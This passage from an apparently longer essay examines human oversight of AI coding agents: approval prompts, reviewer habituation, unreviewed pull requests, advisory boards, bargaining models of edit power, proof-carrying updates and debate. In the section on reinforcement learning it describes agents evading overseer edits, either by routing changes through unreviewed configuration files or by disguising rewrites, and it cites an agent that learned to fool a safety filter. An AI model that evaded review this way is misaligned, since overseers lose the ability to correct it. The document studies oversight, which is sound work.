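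Evidence from outside the company is consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how often review works, because people don't report damage that a prompt prevented.

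Asking for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one, even though that guard seems safer. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers, so it shows how the effect could arise but not how many requests it takes.

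Fewer prompts are not enough on their own, however. Another group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through, compared with 40% when people reviewed every action individually. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

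Some developers prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it when needed, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that these developers review approval requests less closely.

### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Code review is slower and leaves a better record. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

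An approval rate can rise because reviewers look less carefully or because the proposals get better. Yu and colleagues suspect less careful review, for several reasons. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas better agents should have affected everyone at about the same time. Agent-written pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to show the largest declines in comments.

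These findings don't settle the matter, because Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers may have learned from experience which tasks to give an agent. The code they reviewed would then be better, giving them good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reviewing, because a pull request can spend most of that time in a queue.

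Reviewers' comments are little help in detecting declining effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of it in their wording, but the median comment was only 11 words long and styles varied widely between reviewers. A team would learn more about whether its reviewers still catch faults by planting a few known ones, as Anthropic's vendor did.

Reviewers are evidently warier of agents where a mistake could do more damage. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) finds that projects merged 61.5% of agent-written security pull requests, a rate 17.7 percentage points lower than for comparable human-written ones. For other pull requests, the gap was only 6.2 points. However, a lower merge rate doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right changes.

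### Merging without review

A reviewer's skill matters only if someone reviews the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. The rest were often reviewed only by another AI. The paper's counts imply that a human reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

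Much of this reflects which projects use agents. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the agent-written ones had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. About 30% and 31%, respectively, had at least one human reviewer. The figures also depend on what counts as review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses the same underlying dataset but keeps only more popular projects and closed pull requests. It counts any human comment as review, and only 11% of its agent-written pull requests had no review.

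In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied merged pull requests in 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written ones had no human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe. But both could be true, since more changes may now get a review while experienced reviewers give each one less attention.

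The share of agents' changes that no human reviews varies widely by type of change. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests received no human review, as did 41% of their refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems.

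Skipping review makes sense for changes that can do little harm, but it is questionable for tests. Although a faulty test doesn't break the payment service directly, it lets later faults through, as the tests for the retry loop did. An unreviewed test can therefore raise the miss rate for every change that relies on it.

Reviews of agents' work also involve fewer people. The no-review rates in the table are higher than the recent ones because they are averages across projects over the whole period.

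| Who examined the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones only if the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. When that person is counted, 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. The figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4% if the agent is treated as a tool and the person who ran it is treated as the author. GitHub follows the stricter approach for Copilot and does not let the person who assigned the task supply a required approval. That seems safer, because someone who asked for a retry loop without thinking of lost replies will probably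 not think of them during the review either.

All these figures count only recorded activity. A developer may read an agent's code closely before opening the pull request and leave no record, or may write "looks good" without reading the code.

### Change advisory boards

Large organisations have long required more formal approval for risky changes. A change advisory board, usually made up of people from outside the team that wrote the change, meets to assess and authorise changes before they go live. The record of these boards is relevant to AI proposals because it is evidence on whether adding a separate layer of approval makes failures rarer.

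DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found no evidence in its 2019 *State of DevOps Report* that more formal external review is associated with a lower change failure rate. It did find that such review slows delivery. Teams then release larger batches less often, and DORA's data supported the idea that this leads to more failures. DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand what the change will do. It still supports review, but recommends that colleagues do it while the work is under way, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what they miss.

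*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by DORA's founders, concludes more bluntly that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). The quoted evidence supports a narrower claim, that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate. These are correlations between organisations, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures. This could hide a real benefit, because approval boards would be concentrated where systems are least stable.

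The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and had access to their records for *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), which covers more than a million changes that 23 firms made to live systems in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA concluded that the approval rate "raises questions" about how effective the boards are.

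As with permission prompts, the approval rate alone is not enough to answer those questions. Suppose that boards approved 950 of every 1,000 major changes, and about 36 of those (3.8%) caused an incident. The boards' miss rate was then about 42% if all 50 rejected changes would also have caused an incident, and 100% if none would have. The records cannot narrow this range because nobody knows what the rejected changes would have done.

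A board that rejects nothing has a miss rate of 100% in its formal verdicts, but it may still be useful. Teams may prepare more carefully because they expect questions, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The FCA suggests that many boards work more like "flight control" than a safety check. DORA likewise sees a continuing role for boards in keeping teams informed of each other's changes.

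Firms send changes to a board because the changes are risky, so the higher incident rate for major changes doesn't show that the boards failed. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the incidents on complexity and on the difficulty of splitting up major changes. Emergency changes, which go through a faster process, led to new incidents only 1.5% of the time. But an emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, and staff may not record further trouble as a new one, so the low rate doesn't show that less review is safe.

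The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. This is compatible with DORA's result, since governance includes planning, risk management and learning from failures as well as the final vote. The difference may also arise because stable firms have less reason to reorganise. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates too, which fits DORA's explanation of how slow approval can make changes riskier.

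## What changes when the overseer can edit or send back a proposal?

A reviewer who notices that the retry loop lacks a payment label can add the label, or send the pull request back with a comment asking the agent to add it. The reviewer therefore has little reason to reject the whole change. Either way, the company gets the retry it wanted without charging customers twice.

A reviewer who edits a proposal decides the content of the change directly. Sending the proposal back leaves the rewriting to the agent, which saves the reviewer effort but requires a second review. Both options help with faults the reviewer has noticed. The power to edit can also improve what the agent proposes in the first place, even if the reviewer never uses it.

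### The threat of an edit

In the veto model, outcomes lie along a line, with the status quo at 0, the proposer's ideal at 1 and the overseer's ideal at 0.3. The proposer offers 0.6, which leaves the overseer no better off than under the status quo.

Now suppose the overseer can rewrite any proposal, but editing takes effort k. If k = 0.1, the effort is as unwelcome to the overseer as an outcome 0.1 away from its ideal. Losses in this model are squared distances, so the effort adds a loss of 0.1² = 0.01.

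If the proposer still offers 0.6, the overseer will change it to 0.3, because it loses only 0.01 by editing and 0.09 by approving or rejecting. The proposer does better to offer 0.4, where the overseer's loss from approving is also 0.01 and an indifferent overseer approves. The overseer's loss therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.01, even though it makes no edits.

More generally, if the overseer's ideal is v, the proposer offers the smallest of 1, 2v and v + k. Easier editing, meaning a smaller k, brings the offer closer to the overseer's ideal. When that ideal is 0.3, the power to edit makes no difference once k reaches 0.3, because the veto alone limits the offer to 0.6.

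Editing helps the overseer most when the veto is weakest. If an outage gives the overseer a loss of 0.49, a proposer facing only a veto can get its whole rewrite approved. An overseer who can edit at k = 0.1 still gets 0.4, because the threat of an edit doesn't depend on how bad the status quo is. But the overseer must be able to write a working fix in time. If the pressure of the outage raises k to 0.5, the proposer can get 0.8.

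k is smaller when the agent reliably follows instructions, because the overseer can usually write a comment and check the result faster than they could write the code. If the agent interprets the comment in its own way, sending the change back is closer to rejecting it and waiting for another proposal.

### What the proposer reveals

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows exactly which change it wants. But an agent that has just traced every path through the payment code may know things the overseer doesn't, and it may have less reason to reveal them if the overseer can rewrite the whole proposal.

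Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) made this argument about legislatures in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees*. A committee can study a problem before it proposes a bill, but the effort is worthwhile only if the bill is likely to survive. If the full legislature can amend the bill freely, the committee may study less and reveal less. The legislature can then do better by promising to vote on the bill without amending it.

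Suppose, for example, that the best change for the overseer is ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the proposer knows ω, and it wants a larger change, ω + 0.1. The overseer would prefer either change to leaving the code alone.

- With only a veto, the proposer offers ω + 0.1 and the overseer approves. The overseer's loss is always 0.1² = 0.01.
- With free editing, an overseer who took the offer at face value would simply subtract 0.1. The proposer would then exaggerate to compensate, and the overseer would have to discount its offers further. In the standard model of such communication, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the most the overseer can learn is whether ω is above or below 0.3. It chooses 0.65 or 0.15 accordingly, and its average loss is about 0.031.

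The power to edit has tripled the overseer's loss here, but it reduces the loss when the two sides want very different things. Suppose the proposer wants ω + 0.4 and the status quo is bad enough that the overseer would approve that. An overseer who can only veto then loses 0.16. An overseer who can edit learns nothing from the proposer, but can choose 0.5 every time and lose only about 0.083 on average.

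The information can also be preserved if editing takes a modest amount of effort. If k is 0.1, removing an excess of 0.1 isn't worth the effort, so the proposer has no reason to exaggerate. The argument therefore gives reviewers a reason to leave small differences of taste alone when the agent knows the code better. It gives them little reason not to add the payment label, which corrects an error that both sides would presumably want to avoid.

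### Menus and repeated proposals

A proposer that is unsure what the overseer wants can offer several versions, which gives the overseer some choice without writing anything. Kartik and colleagues show that under fairly common conditions, the proposer's best menu contains every outcome from some minimum c up to its ideal outcome, 1.

If c is 0.5, an overseer whose ideal is 0.3 chooses 0.5 and reduces its loss from 0.09 to 0.04. An overseer whose ideal is 0.2 rejects the whole menu, because the status quo is closer to its ideal than 0.5 is. A more risk-averse proposer lowers c, because a wider menu makes a veto less likely. A proposer raises c if it believes the overseer probably wants much the same outcome, so an overseer known for agreeing with the agent should expect a narrower choice.

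A proposer can also leave moderate options off a menu. In an example from Ali and colleagues, the proposer knows that the overseer has one of two ideals but not which. If these are 0.3 and 0.55, and losses are measured by distance from the ideal, either type of overseer would accept a single offer of 0.6. The proposer can instead offer a choice between 0.1 and 1. An overseer at 0.3 takes 0.1, while an overseer at 0.55 is equally far from both options and, in the model, takes 1. The proposer prefers this menu if it thinks the chance that the ideal is 0.55 is more than about 56%.

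An overseer whose ideal is 0.55 now ends up 0.45 away from it instead of 0.05. This would be like a reviewer at the payment company having to choose between a one-line patch and a complete rewrite when they want something in between.

The proposer can get nearly the same result by making one offer after another. In one equilibrium, it first offers slightly less than 0.1. An overseer whose ideal is 0.3 accepts, and one whose ideal is 0.55 rejects. After a rejection, the proposer concludes that the overseer wants a larger change and offers 1 from then on. Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". When the lower ideal is more likely, there is another equilibrium in which the offers start high and come down to 0.6.

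A bare rejection can lead to a worse proposal next time, because the agent has to guess why the overseer rejected the last one. An overseer who can edit avoids this by changing the value to 0.55. A comment asking for 0.55 also works if the agent follows it.

### Writing a change instead of choosing one

The search theorem also does not apply to an automated overseer that can edit proposals by writing its own patch. The theorem rules out an automated overseer that finds an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, but Moser and colleagues prove it only for "proposal-respecting" searchers, which may only return something on the list.

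In this setting, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The proof uses a current program that scores 0 and a list whose first candidate does the opposite of what the searcher's verdict requires. An overseer that can edit doesn't need to judge that candidate, because it can ignore the list and write a one-line program that outputs 1. This program scores 1, which improves on the current program, so the proof's construction doesn't defeat this overseer.

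The escape works only because the overseer knows that the current program scores 0. Suppose that an automated overseer with the power to edit were sound and weakly complete for every current program p. Give it a list that contains the one-line program, and consider the two possible scores of p:

- If p scores 0, the list contains an improvement, so the overseer must return something.
- If p scores 1, nothing can score higher, so the overseer must return nothing.

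Anyone could then tell whether p outputs 1 on input 0 by checking whether the overseer returned anything. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can do this for every program, so such an overseer cannot exist.

In practice, the case for editing is strongest when the current version has a known fault. If a test shows that the payment service fails whenever the bank is slow, the reviewer knows it needs improving and can concentrate on writing a fix. Without a known fault, the reviewer first has to decide whether the current version needs changing, and being able to edit doesn't help with that. Real fixes are also much harder to write than a program that outputs 1, and they can break something else.

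### How a learning agent responds to corrections

The proposers in these models anticipate edits because they reason strategically. An AI agent might instead learn about edits from experience, and its response would then depend on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes this response for several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions.

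The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt add a rule for what actually happens:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without an overseer, the probability that an action takes effect equals the probability that the agent's policy assigns to it. With an overseer who edits, the agent may choose one action while another takes effect. This setting is called a modified-action Markov decision process.

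Suppose the payment agent can submit a change through the reviewed branch or put it in a configuration file that nobody reviews. Using the file reduces its reward by 1. It then proposes either a rewrite, which earns a reward of 10 if it takes effect, or a small fix, which earns 6. On the reviewed branch, the overseer replaces a rewrite with the small fix nine times out of ten.

An agent that proposes rewrites on the reviewed branch will earn an average of 6.4 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10), compared with 9 (10 − 1) through the configuration file. The table shows how each kind of learner responds to this difference.

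| Learning method | Value it assigns to the reviewed branch | Route it learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms | 6.4 | Configuration file |
| Q-learning | 10 | Reviewed branch |
| Sarsa, updated with the action the agent chose | 10 | Reviewed branch |
| Sarsa, updated with the action that took effect | 6.4 | Configuration file |

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward. They take full account of the overseer's edits, so they can learn to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent may do this. It may steer towards places where the overseer has less influence, such as the configuration file, or it may shape the proposal so that it doesn't trigger an edit, for instance by making a rewrite look like a small fix.

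Q-learning estimates the value Q of each action from the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount on future rewards (set to 1 in the example). The equation uses the best next action as though it will take effect. It does not include P_A, so the overseer's edits cannot change the result. The agent therefore acts as if nobody will ever correct it and has no incentive to avoid the reviewed branch.

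Sarsa updates its estimate using the next action under the current policy, rather than the best next action as in Q-learning. When the overseer can edit actions, the next action could be either the one the agent chose or the one that took effect. Using the chosen action gives the same result as Q-learning. If Sarsa uses the action that took effect, the estimate includes the effects of later edits, which gives the agent an incentive to reach states where the overseer edits less. This second version does not always have a stable solution.

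Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues also found that Sarsa adapts to modifications and Q-learning ignores them. They suspected this depended on whether a method learns about the policy it is currently following or a different one. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not determine which methods adapt, because one version of Sarsa learns about its current policy and still ignores modifications.

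These results come from small, idealised settings and don't predict how a particular coding agent will behave. But the problem has arisen in practice. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce actions that fooled the automated filter meant to block unsafe ones.

Ignoring edits also has a drawback, because the Q-learning agent keeps proposing rewrites that the overseer has to replace. Replacing the action doesn't teach the agent what the overseer prefers, so developers who want it to learn that preference have to put it into the reward or the training data.

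### What an edit can teach

Edits make good training data because they carry much more information than an approval or rejection, which conveys at most one bit and usually less. If a user approves 97% of prompts, each decision conveys about 0.19 bits on average.

In the line model, if the overseer rejects 0.7, the proposer learns only that the overseer's ideal is below 0.35. If the overseer instead edits the proposal to 0.3, the proposer learns the ideal exactly. With only approvals and rejections, the proposer would need about six well-chosen offers, each answered honestly, to locate an ideal between 0 and 0.5 to within 0.01.

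In practice, rejections often come without explanation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests that developers had written with Claude Code and found that 59 had no comment or discussion explaining why. In another 11, the project chose a different solution. An agent could learn a good deal by comparing its own version with the chosen solution, but very little from a rejection with no explanation.

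Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) formalize learning from edits in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round, the system proposes the option it currently rates highest, and the user returns a somewhat better one. The user never has to supply the best option or give a score. The system rates each option by a weighted sum of its numerical features. After each round, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own proposal.

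The measure of success is regret, which is how much worse the system's proposal is than the best available option. After T rounds,

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

R is the largest possible length of an option's feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user's edits are expected to achieve. Each ξ measures how far an edit falls short of that share.

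The bound is 4/√T if R‖w*‖ is 1 and every edit achieves half the possible improvement, with no shortfalls. Average regret is then at most 0.4 after 100 edits and 0.1 after 1,600.

The system's proposal already had the highest rating under the current weights, so a correction never reinforces them, and their squared length grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, their length is at most 2R√T. The total improvement from all the edits is at most ‖w*‖ times that length, so it grows no faster than √T. Since each edit achieves at least a share α of the possible improvement, total regret can't grow faster than √T either, and average regret shrinks towards zero.

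Language models can learn from edits without changing their weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model infer a written description of a user's preferences from the user's edits, then reuse it in similar situations. On summarising and email-writing tasks, the output needed less editing than with the alternatives they tried. Another language model simulated the users, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people edit.

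The shortfall terms in the bound matter most for oversight. If reviewers repeatedly overlook missing payment labels, their edits don't correct that fault and the shortfalls persist. With α at 0.5 and an average shortfall of 0.2, the bound never drops below 0.4, however many edits the system receives.

### How often reviewers revise agents' changes

Agents' pull requests are often merged without visible revision. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 human-written ones. Of the merged ones, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the human ones had no further commits (saved sets of edits) after submission. A later commit could come from the agent, its user or a reviewer, so these figures don't show how often an overseer asked for the revision.

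*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) covers several agents and finds fewer modifications. Core developers, who do much of a project's work, modified 28.3% of the 1,060 agent-written pull requests they had accepted, while peripheral developers modified 23.5% of 5,759. In one case, a reviewer noticed a missing version update that could have broken the code, and the developer added seven lines to fix it.

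*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* distinguishes reviewers' edits from requests for revision in 364 merged pull requests from agents. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 the reviewer edited the code directly. There was no visible feedback or edit in 288, and the record for the remaining 20 was unclear. Reviewers prompted revisions or edited the code in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. This difference may reflect how people use each agent as much as the quality of its code.

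A low rate of revision is hard to interpret. In the bargaining model, the threat of an edit affects the proposal even when the overseer makes no edits. A project could also have few revisions because the agent's work is good, because the agent's user corrected the code before submitting it, or because the reviewer didn't look closely.

The revisions suggest what reviewers can repair. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found that reviewers' interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, configuration or project conventions, and less often with core functionality. Reviewers do raise deeper problems in their comments, however. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to classify about 19,000 review comments, and the largest group, 38.5%, concerned the code's functions and logic.

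Pull requests with some kinds of problems are more likely to be merged than those with others. Documentation was the main theme in 12.5% of accepted pull requests and 6.4% of rejected ones, while security was the main theme in 3.1% and 5.6%, respectively. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers are willing to help polish a change whose logic is sound. These differences are small and come from many comparisons, and the model that labeled the themes matched a human's labels only 79% of the time.

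Sending a change back also seems to work less well with agents than with people. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that more review activity goes with a higher chance of merging for human-written pull requests but a lower chance for agent-written ones. One explanation is that human authors use the discussion to bring the code closer to what the reviewer wants, while a long discussion of an agent's code indicates problems with it. Harder tasks could also produce this pattern.

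Revisions take up reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It is also hard to predict which changes will need the extra work. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) could predict quite accurately from the information available at submission whether a project would merge a pull request, but had much less success predicting the number of comments or the time to merge.

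The best evidence about the burden on whole companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code activity, task lists and calendars. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them.

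After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the number of completed tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Review became a bottleneck. It took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

This comparison is stronger than simply comparing agent-written with human-written code, because it follows the same firms over time. It still assumes that adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other firms. It also does not show whether reviewers asked for more changes because the code was worse or because they had become more careful. Either way, reviewers at these firms were sending work back, and this took up much of the time that the agents saved.

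Public projects show a different trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests in open-source AI projects and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, before coding agents were common. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, though their attention to each pull request could have held steady if pull requests became longer.

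Some faults survive whatever revision takes place. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code after it is merged. When they do modify it, they are more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to new needs.

### What repair is worth

The value formula can now include editing. Suppose that the overseer repairs a share r of the changes it would otherwise reject, and that each repair brings a net gain g after the cost of the work. The overseer flags harmful changes correctly at a rate of h(1 − m) and good changes wrongly at a rate of (1 − h)a. Editing therefore adds

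r·g·[h(1 − m) + (1 − h)a]

With the payment company's numbers, r = 0.8 and g = 0.7, this is

0.8 × 0.7 × [0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.05] = 0.56 × 0.0675 = 0.0378

The value per proposal rises only from −0.3975 to −0.3597. About 70% of the improvement comes from good changes the reviewer would otherwise have rejected by mistake. Even if the reviewer could repair every flagged change at no cost, the value would rise only to −0.33. The company's main loss is the 1.2 units per proposal from harmful changes the reviewer approves, and the reviewer doesn't edit those because nothing looks wrong with them.

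The gain is also small enough that extra review work could cancel it. If revision requests raised the average cost of a review from 0.1 to 0.14, the company would be slightly worse off than with a plain veto.

Learning from edits has the same limit. Suppose the agent learned to avoid every kind of mistake that reviewers catch. The share of harmful proposals would fall from 5% to 3%, but reviewers would miss all the remaining ones. The value would then be 0.97 × 0.95 − 0.03 × 40 − 0.1 = −0.3785, only a slight improvement.

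Editing is worth much more to a suspicious reviewer. With a miss rate of 0.11 and a false rejection rate of 0.44, the veto alone was worth about 0.21 per proposal. This reviewer flags about 46% of all proposals, and most of the flagged ones are good, so the same power to repair adds about 0.26 and brings the value to roughly 0.47. A mistaken objection now usually leads to some extra work instead of the loss of the whole change, so the reviewer can reasonably object more often.

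These figures assume that a repair removes the harm. A reviewer with only a vague suspicion may fix the wrong thing and approve a change that still charges customers twice, whereas rejecting it would have been safe. With the original reviewer, editing becomes worse than rejecting if more than about 6% of repairs to harmful changes leave the fault in place. With the suspicious reviewer, the threshold is about 18%. A repaired change therefore needs a new review, preferably with a test that reproduces the fault.

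## Does asking for a justification help?

A reviewer can't repair the retry loop without first noticing that something is wrong with it. Asking the agent why the loop is safe might bring the fault to light. The reply could take three forms:

- **A certificate** is evidence that the reviewer can check without trusting the agent, such as a test that deliberately loses the bank's reply and counts the charges.
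- **An answer** responds to a question the reviewer chose, such as "what happens if the bank took the money but its reply never arrived?"
- **A persuasive account** is text that makes the change seem right, such as a description that says the loop "handles bank timeouts safely".

How the reviewer uses the reply matters as much as what the agent writes. If the agent replies with a test that nobody runs or reads, the test only makes the change seem more justified.

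Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, explains how a weak overseer can use certificates and answers to check a much stronger proposer. It doesn't guarantee that a persuasive account will let the overseer do the same.

### Checking is easier than finding

Suppose a service has 300 on/off settings and a long list of rules about which settings can go together. There are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can try them all. But if an agent proposes one combination, a computer can check it against every rule in moments.

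Problems like this belong to the class NP. If the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that finding a certificate can be far harder than checking one. The overseer can therefore be much less capable than the agent proposing the change, and the agent can't get an invalid certificate accepted by writing persuasively.

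How much this helps with real code depends on what the certificate has to show. One run that charges a customer twice proves that the retry loop is harmful, and anyone can replay it. A proof that the loop is safe has to cover every possible run, so no single run is enough. Short certificates are therefore more useful to someone looking for a fault than to an agent seeking approval, which has to show that there are no faults.

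The agent could do this with a mathematical proof, but someone has to state exactly what it should prove. A proof that the loop sends at most three requests would be valid, but it wouldn't show that no customer pays twice. Proving that would require a correct description of how the bank treats repeated requests, which is not in the diff.

### Updates that carry a proof

An overseer could still approve only the changes that come with a proof. Moser and colleagues call these proof-carrying updates. The gate checks whether the agent has supplied a valid proof, in a fixed proof system, that the new version scores higher than the current one. The gate is sound as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

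The standard example is the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, the average value of the results by its own measure.

The price of soundness is that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Take the simple score from earlier, which is 1 only if a program outputs 1 on input 0. A new version that outputs 1 is an improvement only if the current program never does, and the current program may run forever without settling the matter. The argument then has three steps:

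1. A computer can list every change the gate would approve, by generating all possible proofs and checking each one.
2. No computer can list every true improvement. Such a list would reveal every program that never outputs 1, and no procedure can list all of those.
3. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the list in step 1. That would produce the complete list that step 2 rules out.

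The improvements in this argument may be as exotic as the trick candidates in Theorem 1. The bigger problem for a software company is that most good changes come with no proof. But a gate that lets nothing harmful through can reject many good changes and still be worth using. With the payment company's numbers and a review cost of 0.1, the gate would break even if the agent could prove only 10.5% of its good changes, provided the company had specified the right thing to prove.

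### Questioning a powerful prover

An overseer who can ask questions can check harder claims than one who receives a single certificate. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time but can choose questions at random. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, which means that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes. These problems include all of NP and others with no known short certificate, such as deciding who wins certain board games on very large boards.

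The central technique is to turn one large claim into a series of smaller ones. Suppose a formula has 50 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the formula's values over all possible settings add up to H. There are about a quadrillion settings, too many for the overseer to compute the sum directly.

1. The prover sends a short polynomial g(x). This should equal the sum over the other 49 variables when the first variable is x.
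2. The overseer checks that g(0) + g(1) = H.
3. The overseer picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, with one variable fewer.
4. After 50 rounds, the claim concerns a single value of the formula, which the overseer calculates directly.

If H is wrong, the correct polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one. If the polynomials have degree 3, the false one agrees with the correct one at no more than three points. The overseer picks r from about a million values (the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of that size), so the chance that the two polynomials agree at r is at most 3 in 1,000,000 per round. If they don't agree, the prover has to defend another false claim. Over 50 rounds, the chance that the overseer fails to detect a wrong H is at most 0.015%.

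This works because a false polynomial is wrong at almost every point the overseer might check. Faults in code usually affect far fewer inputs. If one payment in 10,000 triggers a double charge, a test of 1,000 random payments has only about a 10% chance of including such a payment. The theorem also requires an exact mathematical claim, so it doesn't apply to an informal one like "this loop is safe".

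Some of the method does carry over. Instead of relying on the tests the agent supplied, reviewers can choose their own failure scenarios, which the agent could not prepare for. They can also favor questions whose answers they can check. For example, a reviewer can ask what happens if a reply is lost and then simulate the loss to check the answer, but the reviewer has to think of the question first.

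### Two AIs and one disputed step

A second AI might think of the right question to ask about a justification. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge also has very little to read. Suppose a calculation has about a million simple logical steps, and an AI called Alice claims that the result is 0. Alice writes down the result of every step. Her opponent, Bob, either concedes or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes about 20 bits, and that step's two inputs and output, for a total of about 23 bits.

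If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong and Bob can point to it, but he has nothing to point to if every step is right. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps adds only one bit to the maximum.

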